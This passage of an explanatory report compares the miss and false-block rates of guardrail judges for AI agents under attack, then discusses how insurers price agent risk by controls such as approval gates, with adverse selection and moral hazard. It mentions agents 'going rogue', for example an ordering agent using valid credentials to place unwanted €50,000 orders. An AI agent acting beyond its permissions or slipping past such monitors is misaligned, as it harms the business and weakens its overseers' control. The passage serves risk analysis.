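| Judge | Miss rate β | False-block rate α | Net benefit per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 10.5% | 7.4% | €5.64 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78% | 3.8% | €0.94 |
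| GPT-4o | 0% | 62% | −€4.47 |

GPT-4o caught every violation, but it would cost the company money because it also flagged most of the permitted steps. Llama Guard 3 missed more than three quarters of the violations but would still be worth using, because each one it caught would save the company so much money.

These agents were under attack, so the results don't show how the guardrail affects ordinary work. TS-Guard was also trained partly on ASB data, though from different subject areas than those in the test. Its training covered attacks rather than a particular company's rules, which may explain why ToolSafe made no significant difference in LeanGuard's tests on customer-service policies.

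### Insurance priced by controls

A company can insure itself against losses that its guardrails fail to prevent, but an existing policy may not cover them. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as unauthorised access. If the procurement agent uses valid credentials to order €50,000 of unwanted office chairs, there has been no unauthorised access. Several insurers, including QBE and Beazley, are reviewing their policy wording.

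Other insurers are explicitly adding AI to professional and cyber policies, and a standard US form from January 2026 lets insurers exclude certain harms from generative AI, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. In November, Cowbell launched a separate policy for AI agents at small and medium-sized firms (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

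Some insurance start-ups link cover to an agent's controls. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, bases the price and availability of its insurance on audit results (Insurance Journal, *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed*, 2025). Harbor, which launched in October 2026 with $10 million, plans to monitor its customers' agents, block bad calls and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, *AI exclusions are spreading*, 2026). An insurer that runs the guardrail can see whether it is on. However, the insurer would pay for missed violations while the customer bore the losses from false blocks, so the insurer would have a reason to set the blocking threshold too low.

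In *Insurance of Agentic AI*, Zhu (2026) proposes a more general method that bases the price mainly on what an agent may do and which controls limit it. An agent that can send payments would cost more to insure than one that only drafts them, even if both used the same model. Approval gates, restricted credentials, logs and the ability to reverse actions would count in the customer's favour. The policy would list each agent with its approved tools, so a company that gave its procurement agent access to payroll would have to tell the insurer.

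Most insurers can't verify such controls from outside. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* identifies this as the most basic obstacle. Suppose two companies each take 10,000 actions a year with the ordering agent's numbers. The company without a gate has an expected loss of €80,000, and the company with one has an expected loss of €8,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge each about €44,000 plus its own costs. The company with the gate would pay more than five times its expected loss and might cancel, leaving the insurer with the riskier customer, a problem economists call adverse selection.

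Insurance can also weaken a company's reasons for keeping a gate, a problem known as moral hazard. If the insurer pays for every violation, the company could switch the gate off and save about €6,500 a year in false blocks and checking costs. A deductible, the part of each loss that the company pays itself, reduces this temptation. With a deductible of €1,000, the gate saves the company €1.80 per action in deductibles and costs it €0.65, so the company still has a reason to keep it on.

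Even an insurer that can verify the controls has little evidence for how large a discount to offer. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that only use AI barely appear. Past claims may also be a poor guide to the worst case, because many customers depend on the same few models. Zhu warns that one faulty model could cause losses at many of them at once. An insurer therefore has the same problem as the company with 40 vendors, and needs to limit its total exposure to each model as well as its exposure to each customer.
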